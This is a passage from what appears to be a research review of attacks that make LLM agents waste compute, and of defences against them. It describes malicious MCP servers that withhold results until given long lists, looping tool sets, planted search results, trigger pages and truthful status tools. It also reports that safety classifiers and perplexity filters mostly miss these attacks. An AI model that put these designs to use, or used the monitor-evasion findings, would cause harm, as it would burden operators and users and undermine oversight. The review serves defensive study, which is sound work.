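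2. The agent could order the filter now. Instead, it decides to check whether the office's machine has the faulty valve. The check seems cheap and responsible, but nobody asked for it.
3. The manufacturer's website identifies affected machines by serial number, which the agent doesn't have. It searches the office's files for a purchase record. Its goal has changed from ordering a filter to finding a serial number.
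4. The files contain an invoice for an older machine that did have the fault. The agent takes this to be the machine in question and looks for a filter that fits the repaired valve.
5. It orders the wrong filter. If it had noticed the mistake at this point and started again, it would have ordered the right one after noon.

Each step is reasonable given the one before, so a monitor that checks steps one at a time might not flag any of them. The warning contains no instruction and no false statement. It is only a few dozen tokens long, but the searches, files and reasoning that follow could use thousands.

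Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, report a real case with the same structure. They asked a search agent running on Tongyi DeepResearch for the identification number of a chemical compound, but planted search results that gave a molecular weight of 325.8 instead. The agent recognised that this was the wrong kind of number, but it then searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's identification number, 160966. The correct answer was 4192.

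### Accidents and attacks

Benchmarks of accidental noise show that a weakness exists, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. An attacker can choose text for its effect, imitate the question, repeat a claim and keep trying variations, so attacks could do more harm than accidental noise. But an attacker often doesn't know the task and may control only one web page, while a benchmark can alter any tool result.

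Neither of the two main studies tests only accidental noise. A model that was given the question wrote most of Lee and colleagues' hard negatives, and Wang, Chen and colleagues optimised their noise against an agent. Only the random documents and chats resemble ordinary clutter, and they usually did less harm.

In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to know the task. They adapted 89 tasks for command-line agents by moving a necessary detail from each request into a file or command output that the agent was likely to read. Next to it they put a harmless, unnecessary errand, such as saving the system's version number to a file. GPT-5.5 carried out 73% of the errands it saw, Gemini 3.1 Pro 88% and Claude Opus 4.7 6%. Most agents that went wrong did both the errand and the task, so the usual result was extra work rather than failure.

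The researchers then varied the errand's wording on two open models. MiniMax-M2.7 carried out 12% of errands unrelated to the task, 32% of those that matched the surrounding files and 50% of those written for the task itself. Placing the errand beside the useful detail raised the rate by 9 to 19 percentage points. Because these errands are instructions, the results may not apply to padding that only states facts.

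*Lazy Grounding* tests something closer to an attack that uses only irrelevant facts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues took benchmark questions and changed one detail, such as a date range, so that the answer changed too. They then added ten search results answering the altered question. Across three models and four benchmarks, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average. The next table shows the results on xbench, a set of difficult search questions. The last column is the share of runs in which the agent gave the planted answer.

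| Model | Clean accuracy | With planted results | Planted answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

The planted results appeared in all 100 runs that the researchers examined for Tongyi and for Gemini. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2, which may be why Gemini did so much better. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, because a true fact about a neighbouring question can be a useful clue.

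Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the planted results pushed out the pages with the real answer. The search tool returned ten results in total, and the ten planted ones closely matched the question. Repetition also seems to matter. In a separate test on Tongyi, accuracy was 49.5% when all ten results supported the same wrong answer and 73.0% when they supported several different ones. Not all the planted facts were true; human checkers could confirm only 34 of a sample of 40.

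Telling GPT-5 mini to check what each piece of evidence supported reduced how often it gave the planted answer from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the agent often replaced the planted answer with a different wrong one.

Other 2026 studies test attacks that distract agents with on-screen content. *ANGLER* (2026) includes an attack called "distraction injection", which puts adversarial content in a warning or status notice beside the normal page. Such notices may be easy to ignore. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) reports that shopping agents rarely acted on banners, perhaps because banners don't interrupt the task. Pop-ups misled Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL-Plus, but GPT-5.1 resisted them well. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), an attacker adds decoy icons to a screenshot, which makes agents, including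 one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, click in the wrong place.

An attack through search also requires the attacker's page to appear in the results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes pages aimed at a likely question and at the follow-up searches an agent would probably make. It assumes that the search engine returns at least one of those pages each time. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) found that a single plausible but false article in first place greatly reduced accuracy, but the researchers put the article there themselves. Zhang, Huang and colleagues simulated the search engine too, to avoid contaminating the real web. None of the three studies measures how often an attacker could get a page into a real search engine's results.

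## Tool servers that keep an agent calling

An attacker who runs a tool server doesn't need to get a page into search results, because the agent's task already requires it to call the server. If each reply gives the agent a reason to call again, the attacker can spread the extra work over many requests instead of fitting it all into one.

### Why loops change the scale

Every model has a maximum output length for a single generation, *M*. However hard a decoy problem is, the model can't write more than *M* tokens in one response to it. But an agent starts a new generation after every tool result, so a server that gets it to make *n* calls raises the limit to

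*n* × *M*,

plus up to *M* more for the final answer. At GPT-6 Astra's limit and price, six tool calls could cost $38.40 in output, against $6.40 for a single response. Nothing fixes *n* in advance unless the operator sets a limit.

The bound covers only what the model writes. The amount it reads grows faster, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, explain. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the total input over *n* generations is

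*nP* + *T* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

because the model reads the first result again in every later generation. Doubling the number of generations roughly quadruples the second term.

The researchers checked this on a model that its provider labelled GPT-5.5. They added 400 tokens of padding to each result in a three-page document search. Compared with a clean run, the second, third and fourth generations had 404, 812 and 1,214 extra input tokens. The total was 2,430, compared with the formula's prediction of 2,400. When they padded only the first result, each later generation still had about 400 extra input tokens.

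The headline figure of 14,293× is much less informative. It is the total input in a session divided by the input of the first generation, so any long session has a high ratio, even without an attack. In a matched comparison over four turns on two providers, two kinds of padded result raised the cost by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. A third kind, which started small and grew, didn't raise it.

The attacker's main problem is to keep the agent calling the tool. Tool results that start small can do more damage over a long session because the agent is more likely to continue. On Llama-3.3-70B, blunt padding ended all nine runs within two turns, while padding that started small led the model to read about 17 times as much, relative to its first prompt.

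### A server that withholds the result

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues solved that problem in *Beyond Max Tokens*, first posted in January 2026, by modifying ordinary MCP servers so that the agent has to do more work before it gets the answer. The attacker controls only the server, and the attack can't start until the agent decides to call the tool.

The altered tool has two extra inputs, a step number and a long list of numbers that the task doesn't need. It can reply in three ways:

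- If the list is complete but steps remain, it reports progress and requests the next step.
- If the model has shortened the list, it requests the full list again and stays on the same step.
- After the last step, it returns the result that the original tool would have returned immediately.

The model writes the list as part of its tool call, so most of the extra tokens are ordinary output rather than reasoning tokens. The attack therefore also works on models that don't reason at length, such as Llama-3.3-70B.

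The researchers describe their changes as text-only because the function names and the final result stay the same. But the server also has to count steps, check the list and withhold the result. Someone who read the server's code could find this logic, but users of a remote server usually can't see the code.

The attacker wants the server text that produces the most output tokens on average, among versions that keep the chance of completing the task above a chosen minimum. To find it, Zhou and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of server versions, each one small edit away from its parent. The search picks the version *u* with parent *v* that has the highest value of

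*Q*(*u*) + *C* √( ln(1 + *N*(*v*)) / (1 + *N*(*u*)) ).

*Q*(*u*) is the version's average score so far, and *N* is the number of times the search has visited each version. As in Kumar and colleagues' search for decoys, the first term gives more weight to versions that have worked, the second gives more weight to versions that have had few tests, and *C* sets the balance between them. The search first looked for edits that got the agent through the steps in order, then for edits that got it to write longer lists.

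The researchers tested six models on 261 queries from a benchmark they call ToolBench (they cite MCPToolBench++) and 203 from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. The table shows the average output tokens per query without and with the attack, and the success rates.

| Model | ToolBench tokens | ToolBench success | BFCL tokens | BFCL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 (315×) | 98.1% → 96.2% | 195 → 77,052 (395×) | 100% → 93.9% |
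| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 (102×) | 94.6% → 80.5% | 770 → 67,585 (88×) | 98.5% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 (100×) | 95.0% → 83.1% | 389 → 67,656 (174×) | 88.8% → 83.3% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 (483×) | 90.8% → 81.2% | 87 → 57,255 (658×) | 83.8% → 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 (333×) | 86.6% → 78.9% | 157 → 68,464 (436×) | 95.4% → 76.3% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 (66×) | 90.4% → 84.3% | 950 → 90,298 (95×) | 98.0% → 92.4% |

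The paper's headline factor of 658× comes from attacking Mistral Large on BFCL, which produced the fewest tokens of any attack. The factor is high mainly because the baseline is only 87 tokens; a low baseline is also the main reason for OverThink's 46×. Seed-32B wrote the most tokens under attack, but its factors are among the lowest.

The server allowed 16,384 tokens per generation, and the attack appears to have used six tool calls, so the ceiling, *nM*, would be 98,304 tokens. The averages in the table are 58% to 92% of that.

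Success fell by about nine points on average, but the real loss of accuracy may be smaller. Under attack, a run counted as a success only if the agent went through the long calls and got the right answer, so an agent that completed the task without the extra work would count as a failure.

The tree search mainly made the attack more reliable. A hand-written version of the server produced 49% to 87% as many tokens as the tree-search version, but its success rates were 8 to 32 percentage points lower.

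### Comparison with decoy problems

Zhou and colleagues also ran OverThink's decoys on the same queries. On ToolBench, the decoys produced averages ranging from 389 tokens (Llama-3.3-70B) to 12,580 (GLM-4.5-Air). They attribute the gap to the 16,384-token limit on a single generation, but most of these averages are far below the limit, so it can't be the main reason.

In a second test, the researchers repeated the decoy over six tool calls, which gave it the same output ceiling as the malicious server. Qwen-3-32B's output rose from 8,743 tokens to 14,389, while GLM-4.5-Air's fell slightly. More turns allow more output, but the attack must also make the model write a lot in each one. The malicious server did this by refusing to continue until it received the full list.

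The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OverThink. Its decoys target models that reason at length, and not all six models do. The queries involved no retrieved documents, so the researchers had to put the decoys in the user's prompt instead.

### From a simulator to a real agent

The results in *Beyond Max Tokens* come from a simulator, a modified version of the Qwen-Agent framework in which the tools returned fixed placeholder outputs. Every task needed a single tool. The researchers acknowledge that results may differ for production agents and for longer tasks with several tools.

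In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the same staged design on a real agent, packaging it as a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They ran it on their own accounts with three commercial models. These are the results at the strongest setting, where the skill required 2,000 numbers at each of five stages.

| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Estimated cost |
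|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 (16.4×) | 267 → 1,273 | $0.019 → $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 (2.9×) | 719 → 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 (5.1×) | 343 → 5,333 | $0.187 → $1.011 |

Every model wrote far fewer than 10,000 numbers. OpenClaw gives its agent a shell, so Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to produce the lists. Coding agents did much the same with OverThink's decoys. Most of the extra cost came from rereading the growing conversation at every step. Claude filled its context and never returned the expected result, but the user would still have paid a dollar.

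These factors are far below 658×, partly because of the scripts and partly because of the baseline. OpenClaw sends a long system prompt with every request, so even a normal request uses many tokens. Dong and colleagues also compared the attack with ordinary requests rather than with the same task run without it. In one Gemini run with a matched baseline, the factor was 8.9×.

Other agents with a shell could take the same shortcut, so the simulator's figures are best read as showing what can happen to an agent that has to write every number itself.

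### Loops made from several tools

Zhou and colleagues' server ends the loop after a set number of steps. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (February 2026), Lee, Jang and colleagues built loops without such a limit. They wrote 14 simple tools and registered them beside ordinary ones. Some of the 14 repeat text, some take the agent through stages of checking and refining, and others suggest side tasks such as testing unusual cases.

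Each tool could plausibly help, but together they form a cycle. An agent might analyse a solution, validate it, refine it and verify it, and then the last tool's reply directs the agent to analyse the solution again. Each call follows from the previous reply, and no reply gives the agent a reason to stop.

The attacker needs no search and no feedback from the model, because the tools' text never changes. Lee and colleagues draw this contrast with *Beyond Max Tokens*. However, the simpler method does not ensure that the agent still reaches an answer. Zhou and colleagues' server holds the real result and eventually returns it, while Lee and colleagues' tools have no result to return and can use up the agent's budget before it finishes.

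Lee and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The first used ReAct, a common pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. With 100 randomly chosen tools plus the 14 malicious ones, its token use rose by up to 14.6×. The second was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant with 44 ordinary tools. Its results, averaged over seven programming problems, varied far more between models.

| Model in Qwen-Code | Normal tokens | With malicious tools | Time |
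|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 (10.9×) | 2.6× |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million (142.4×) | 27.5× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million (22.4×) | 9.5× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million (5.5×) | 7.1× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million (101.3×) | 10.4× |

These totals count input as well as output, so they include all the rereading. With only seven problems, a few very long runs can dominate the average. GLM-4.6 reached 971× on one problem, and some of the most extreme runs exhausted their budget and produced no output, which a user would notice immediately.

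The effect on the ReAct agents' answers depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most models kept nearly all their accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval's programming tasks, three models' accuracy fell below 10%.

The HumanEval scores warrant some caution because the baselines look poor. In a related test that suppressed hesitation words, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only 34% of the tasks without any malicious tools, whereas o3-mini solved 93% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The ReAct setup, with its 100 random tools, may have caused many failures by itself.

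Lee and colleagues' claim that no single step looks abnormal is only partly true of these tools, because some replies contain an order to call a particular tool immediately, which an attentive reader would find odd. The study does show that an attacker can get very large increases with almost no engineering, at least on these late-2025 models.

### What else an attacker can control

Three other attacks lengthen an agent's work without using a server that withholds results. In OTora, the attacker controls a web page and text that leads the agent to it. The Sponge Tool Attack changes only the wording of the request, and OverServe combines a request with a tool that returns truthful output. OTora and the Sponge Tool Attack appeared at ICML 2026, and OverServe followed in November.

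#### OTora: a trigger and a web page

The attack in *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) has two parts. A short trigger, planted in text that the agent reads, gets it to open the attacker's page. That page contains a laborious decoy problem and further text meant to keep the agent reasoning at length in later steps. The split helps because agents often shorten or summarise what they read on a busy shopping site, which could destroy a long decoy. A short trigger is more likely to survive, and the attacker can keep the second page uncluttered.

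The researchers tested agents on 50 shopping tasks, 50 email tasks and 50 operating-system tasks. Once the trigger had worked, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 5.1 to 5.7 times as many reasoning tokens, Llama-3.1-70B 9.7 to 10.8 times and GPT-OSS-120B 9.1 to 10.0 times. These counts include only the visible thoughts and actions in the agent's log, not hidden reasoning. A shopping task on Llama-3.1-70B took 325 seconds instead of 30, and accuracy stayed about the same.

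The text meant to affect later steps made the attack more dependable, raising the share of runs in which it worked from 60% to 92%. It didn't make the attack stronger than the best one-off decoy, which reached 10.2× on the same shopping tasks.

The results depend on an attacker who knows a lot about the task and the model. By default, the researchers tuned both parts of the attack to each task, and they had full access to the weights of the two open models. With Llama-3.1-70B, the whole attack worked on 87% of shopping tasks. When they tuned it on one task and tried it on 50 others, the success rate fell to 31%. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, where they had only ordinary access, the figures were 48% and 19%. The models are also old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents would open such a page.

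#### The Sponge Tool Attack: only the request

In *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026), the attacker has much less access and can only submit requests, not alter the tools or the model. A language model rewrites each question so that it keeps its meaning but leads the agent to call more tools. This model first rewrote 17 sample questions, while a second model criticised its attempts and a third turned the successful ones into reusable strategies.

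Across six models and 13 datasets, the rewritten questions added an average of 1.0 to 3.3 tool calls when the agent could make up to 15, and 0.9 to 3.6 when it could make up to 40. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six, made 2.1 extra calls under the lower limit and 1.7 under the higher one. In tests on two of the models, accuracy changed by less than three points under all four agent frameworks.

The conference summary of *Sponge Tool Attack* describes agents as "substantially less efficient", which seems strong for one to four extra calls. That description could be fair if agents normally make very few calls or the tools are expensive, but Li and Wang report the average increase rather than amplification factors. In a later comparison on two tasks, the attack's amplification stayed below 2×.

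#### OverServe: a truthful tool and an ordinary request

That comparison comes from Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe*. Their attacker subscribes to an AI agent offered by a business software company. The subscription is a flat fee, so the company bears the cost of any extra work the agent does. The company also lets customers propose tools, which it reviews before use.

The attacker submits a tool that checks whether a background job has finished, such as copying changes to a staff directory. The tool reports the job's status accurately, and each call ends normally. The attacker then gives the agent an ordinary task and adds that the job should finish before the agent stops. If colleagues keep changing the directory, the job never finishes, so the agent keeps checking.

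Yu and colleagues had language models review the tool's code and the request separately. They also ran the tool on a quiet system, where it had to report completion within two calls. The selected pairs of tool and request passed all three checks, some narrowly. One request scored 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75 in three reviews, with a pass mark of 0.70.

The control experiments are the best part of the paper. They used Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 40 model turns, and the agent's task was to create a chat channel and post a message.

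| Request and tool | System | All calls | Status checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, tool available | Changing | 4 | 0 |
| Matched request, no status tool | Changing | 7 | 0 |
| Matched request and tool | Quiet | 5 | 1 |
| Matched request and tool | Ten changes, then quiet | 37 | 33 |
| Matched request and tool | Changing | 40 | 36 |

The tool and the request each did little alone, and even together they were harmless on a quiet system, where a reviewer testing both would have seen a single status check.

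The last row also shows that the limit determined the size of the effect. With a limit of 200 iterations on a similar task, the agent made 200 calls, 40 times the normal five. With a limit of 400, it might well have reached 80 times.

Results on other tasks varied widely by model. Across five business benchmarks, the geometric mean increase in calls was 19.3× for Qwen3.8-27B, 17.8× for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 8.1× for Nemotron-3-Super and 4.1× for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude often stopped on its own. On the channel task with a limit of 200 calls, it stopped after 26. It apparently detected that further checks were pointless, or at least stopped sooner than the other models.

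The headline figure of 93.88× also comes from Claude, but in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, where the researchers counted requests to the apps instead of tool calls. Claude made about 2,700 requests within a limit of 60 interactions, so it must often have made dozens in one interaction, presumably with a loop in its code. The number of model calls therefore can't have risen by anywhere near 94×.

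Status checks are also short. In matched tests on two tasks, total tokens rose by a median of 8.7×, mostly from rereading earlier text. With most of the repeated text left out, the estimated increase was only 1.6×. A provider with good caching might therefore lose much less money than the number of calls suggests, although the agent would still be busy.

The changing systems were simulations, and the researchers chose tasks and pairs on which the attack worked. Every run passed the original task checks, but the checks covered only the channel and the message, not whether the directory had finished updating.

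### Six attacks compared

The factors in this table measure different things, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Agents tested | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Max Tokens | A server the task needs | Simulated tool user | 66× to 658× output tokens |
| Clawdrain | An installed skill and its script | OpenClaw | 2.7× to 16.4× input tokens |
| Overthinking Loops | Extra tools beside the normal ones | ReAct agents, Qwen-Code | Up to 14.6× and 142× total tokens |
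| OTora | Trigger text and a web page | Shopping, email and operating-system agents | 5.1× to 10.8× visible reasoning |
| Sponge Tool Attack | The wording of the request | Four agent frameworks | 0.9 to 3.6 extra calls |
| OverServe | The request and a truthful tool | Business and coding agents | 1.4× to 94× calls or app requests |

In all of these attacks, each step looks like part of the task. A progress report suggests that the result is close, a validation tool offers a useful check, and a pending job gives the agent a good reason to look again later. The agent chooses its next step based on its current input, which usually makes another call seem more sensible than abandoning work that looks nearly finished.

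Some of the messages look less ordinary than others. The automatic monitors in Zhou and colleagues' tests flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, but a person who saw a tool require thousands of meaningless numbers would ask why. Whether anyone sees the request depends on the interface. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal can reduce them to a short progress message and a scheduled job may show nothing until someone reads the logs.

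OverServe comes closest to having no anomalous messages. Its 36 status checks all returned accurate answers to a reasonable question, and only the number of checks was unusual. A slow but legitimate job can produce just as many.

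## Filtering, monitoring and training against padding

An operator can screen text before the model reads it, watch the model while it works, or train the model to ignore planted tasks. Few existing techniques were designed to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues surveyed resource consumption threats and found that most methods for shortening reasoning aim to save money on ordinary requests. In March 2026 they described explicit defences for agents as largely unexplored, although researchers have since proposed some.

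### Guardrails

The first check on incoming text is usually a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs. Kumar and colleagues tested a general decoy, planted in story problems, against three guardrails: Llama Guard, an open classifier that judges whether a prompt is safe, and two industry products, Lakera and GA Guard. None flagged the decoy.

Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that these tools look for signs of a jailbreak, such as strange strings of characters or content that breaks a policy, and a maths puzzle has neither. This is hardly a failure for Llama Guard, because the puzzle is safe in the sense that it checks. The result is more worrying for tools sold as protection against prompt injection, because a general decoy comes with an order to solve it before answering the user, and a retrieved document should not contain such an order.

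Kumar and colleagues suggest a detector that flags passages that don't fit the document around them, but they didn't build one. It would probably catch a Markov decision process in the middle of a murder mystery, but a decoy disguised as a landing simulation in an article about Mars would be harder to catch.

A guardrail that is itself a language model reads untrusted text and uses computing time, so an attacker may be able to slow it down too. Zhang and colleagues cite a June 2026 paper on denial-of-service attacks against agents' guardrails in *Persistent Billable State*.

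### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds surprising. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gives each token a probability *p* based on the tokens before it, perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p* ).

A score of 13 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores higher than normal prose. The filter takes little compute, because a small model can score a text in one pass without generating anything.

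Zhou and colleagues tried this on their malicious tool server. They scored the user's query and the tool's first response, and used the higher score. They set the threshold at the highest score of any description from the original, benign tools.

| Scoring model | Threshold | Decoy problem | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3 | 17.2 | 13.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 38.6 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
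| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 18.8 | 15.1 |

Neither attack came close to the threshold, partly because one oddly worded description can set it very high. But a filter strict enough to catch the server would have to reject text that scores about 13, and would presumably reject many legitimate tool descriptions too. Language models wrote and edited the server's text, which helps explain why it is predictable to other language models.

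Perplexity filters make more sense against machine-searched gibberish, such as the triggers of Wallace and colleagues. Most padding is fluent.

### Relevance filtering and paraphrasing

An application can rewrite everything it retrieves instead of looking for attacks. A relevance filter keeps only the passages relevant to the user's question. A paraphraser restates the whole text in new words, which may break up a carefully constructed decoy. Kumar and colleagues tested both on MuSR story problems with a Markov decision process as the decoy, using GPT-4o as the filter. Their results table omits the name of the model that answered the questions. The factors below are recomputed from the token counts, and the last column gives the score for keeping decoy material out of the answer.

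| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Stays on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | General | 3,710 (6.9×) | 100% | 100% |
| Relevance filter | General | 3,030 (5.6×) | 0% | 0% |
| Relevance filter | Fitted | 450 (0.8×) | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 (0.5×) | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted | 820 (1.5×) | 40% | 100% |

The relevance filter failed badly against general decoys. Most of the extra reasoning remained, and every answer was wrong and only about the decoy, which the user would at least notice. GPT-4o probably kept the puzzle and removed the story. General decoys can include a claim that the puzzle is crucial to answering the question, which can lead a filter to treat the puzzle as the most relevant passage.

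The filter removed the excess reasoning caused by fitted decoys, but accuracy was only half its normal level. Kumar and colleagues designed these decoys with filtering in mind, tying the puzzle to facts that most questions need, so a filter that removes the puzzle is likely to remove the facts too. The attack then causes wrong answers instead of slowing the model.

Paraphrasing worked better. It removed the extra tokens from general decoys and limited the increase from fitted decoys to 50%. Kumar and colleagues call that increase substantial, which overstates a rise of 280 tokens.

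These figures seem to rest on very few questions. Every accuracy is a multiple of 10%, which would fit a sample of ten. Without any defence, the attack reportedly raised accuracy from 60% to 100%, although the same decoy lowered it for most models in the larger murder-mystery test. For filtering with fitted decoys, the text gives 40% but the table gives 30%. The text also describes a loss of roughly half, which fits the table.

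The table also lacks an important control, which is the accuracy after filtering or paraphrasing a clean document. The clues in MuSR stories are spread over hundreds of words, and many are only implicit, so a filter could easily remove some of them even without an attack. Without that control, readers can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the attack caused.

Paraphrasing is also expensive. The Wikipedia material in Kumar and colleagues' FreshQA test came to about 7,000 tokens per question, so a paraphrase of similar length would require about as many output tokens. The general decoy added about 3,000 reasoning tokens on GPT-5 and 6,600 on o1. An operator who paraphrased every article with the same model could therefore spend more on the defence than the attack would have cost, and would pay for it on every request, whether or not there was an attack. Using a cheaper model or storing paraphrases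 of frequently read pages could reduce the cost, but whether the defence saves money overall would still depend on how common attacks are.

### Monitors that read the reasoning or the trajectory

An operator can also monitor what the model does with text that gets past the filters. Decoy problems should be easy to spot at this stage because the model works through them in its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues propose having a smaller model or a set of simple rules check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, but they didn't test the idea. When a model's raw reasoning is hidden, only the provider could run this check properly. Reasoning monitors also depend on visible reasoning, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable.

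Zhou and colleagues tested three monitors on their own tool-server attack and on OverThink's decoys. One was a prompt asking the model to reflect on its behaviour and abort if anything looked suspicious. The other two were safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, which read the whole trajectory and labelled it safe or unsafe. All three often flagged the decoys, but none flagged more than 3% of the tool-server attacks.

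Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of harm involved. A safety classifier learns to recognise content such as threats or instructions for making weapons, and a long list of numbers or a progress report from a tool contains nothing of that kind. The harm lies in the total amount of work compared with what the task needed. A classifier that examines only content cannot make that comparison, so it could classify every message correctly and still miss the attack.

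This can't be the whole explanation, because the harm from decoy problems is also economic, and the classifiers often flagged them. They may have reacted to the order to do something unrelated to the task. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the decoy would have stood out because it was in the user's query. That might also be why Llama-Guard-3 did so much better here than Llama Guard did in Kumar and colleagues' test, although Llama-Guard-3 was newer and saw the whole trajectory. The high detection rates for decoys are hard to interpret because the account of the test doesn't mention false alarms.

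The self-monitoring prompt fails for a different reason. The server presents the long list as a required part of using the tool, and the same model that has already accepted this is then asked whether anything is wrong, so the check is not very independent.

### A baseline of normal tool use

Zhou and colleagues conclude that future defences should compare an agent's behaviour with a baseline of normal tool use. Their malicious server made every model write, on average, at least 65 times as many tokens as usual, an increase that a monitor could detect without interpreting the trajectory's content. The monitor could also track how often the agent calls each tool, the length of each call's inputs, and whether consecutive calls are nearly identical.

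Real work varies much more than these single-tool queries. An agent that fixes software might reasonably make three calls on one task and three hundred on the next, so an attacker could add many calls without exceeding the normal range.

The August 2026 review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* describes monitoring tool sequences and resource use as more robust than fixed prompt filters. It adds that such monitoring takes computing power and that attacks spread over several steps can get past simple rules. None of the work it reviewed directly addressed detecting anomalies during execution.

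Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, published in November, designed a defence specifically for resource exhaustion in agents. It is meant for managed services such as customer support, where the operator controls a trusted program called the host. A task runs like this:

1. The host loads a fixed plan of subtasks. Each has a list of allowed tools and a test for completion that the agent can't see.
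2. The agent works on a subtask however it likes, but every model call and tool call goes through a gateway that counts tokens.
3. The gateway looks at recent calls for repeated errors, identical calls and loops that make no progress. If it finds too many, it stops normal work on the task.
4. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the actual business records, such as an order database, before unlocking the next one.

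The last step matters most against a malicious tool server. Zhou and colleagues' server kept agents going by reporting that they had reached the next stage, but the host ignores progress that a tool merely reports. It would count five stages of number lists as five calls that changed nothing. The thresholds determine whether the gateway would stop the agent in time.

The system also gives each subtask a one-time token budget, and it sets that budget from honest runs. Suppose that a subtask takes *m* model calls. Let *cⱼ* be the tokens that call *j* actually used, and *qⱼ* the most it could have used, given its input and the output limit. Since the gateway reserves the maximum before each call, the subtask needs a budget of

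*Y* = max over *j* of (*c*₁ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ).

For example, three calls might use 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens when they could have used up to 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000. Adding each call's maximum to the tokens used by earlier calls gives 5,000, 7,500 and 10,500, so the subtask needs 10,500 tokens even though it used only 7,500.

Chen and colleagues take the most demanding subtask from each training task, choose a high value from that distribution, and adjust it according to how well it predicts tasks left out of the calculation. They caution that the adjustment is empirical and carries no statistical guarantee. The method produces one reference figure for all subtasks under the same configuration. This is simple, but it gives an easy subtask roughly the same budget as a hard one, so an attacker can waste whatever the easy subtask doesn't need.

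Chen and colleagues report that the system limits total token use and preserves performance on ordinary tasks. Those results assume that nobody has compromised the host or the gateway. The design also needs tasks that the operator can plan in advance and check against trusted records, such as a customer's refund. It doesn't suit an open-ended web search, because no database records whether the agent has learned enough.

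### Detecting runaway reasoning from inside the model

The model's operator can also inspect its internal state. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector called RADAR that uses attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it writes the next one. RADAR sorts reasoning into four states: direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless looping.

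RADAR calculates how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. It also compares how much attention words that occur in both places get in each. On a distilled Qwen model, this second measure averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for useful reflection, against 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for loops. A simple classifier combines the two measures with the length of the output so far. Across five open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, it identified the state correctly 89.8% of the time on average.

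RADAR can warn of a loop quite early. On maths problems with a missing premise, models that looped began repeating themselves after an average of 4,447 tokens, while RADAR reached 50% confidence after 450. In the LoopLLM attack, repetition began after 2,141 tokens. RADAR reached 50% confidence after 997 tokens but 90% only after 2,461, when the loop was already under way. An operator who wants to act early therefore has to act on weak evidence. These averages include only successful attacks, so they don't show how often harmless reasoning would produce the same confidence.

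When RADAR detects trouble, it can push the model's attention back towards its normal pattern. This lowered the average share of responses that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%, so almost three quarters of the loops still happened. The reduction ranged from 16 percentage points on two distilled DeepSeek models to 2.4 points on Qwen3.6-27B. Each model's rates are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 prompts per model, so 2.4 points would be three prompts.

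Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 0.8 points for one model and rose for the other four, including a gain of 10.4 points for Qwen3.6-27B. An improvement that large is surprising for a defence and may be partly due to chance.

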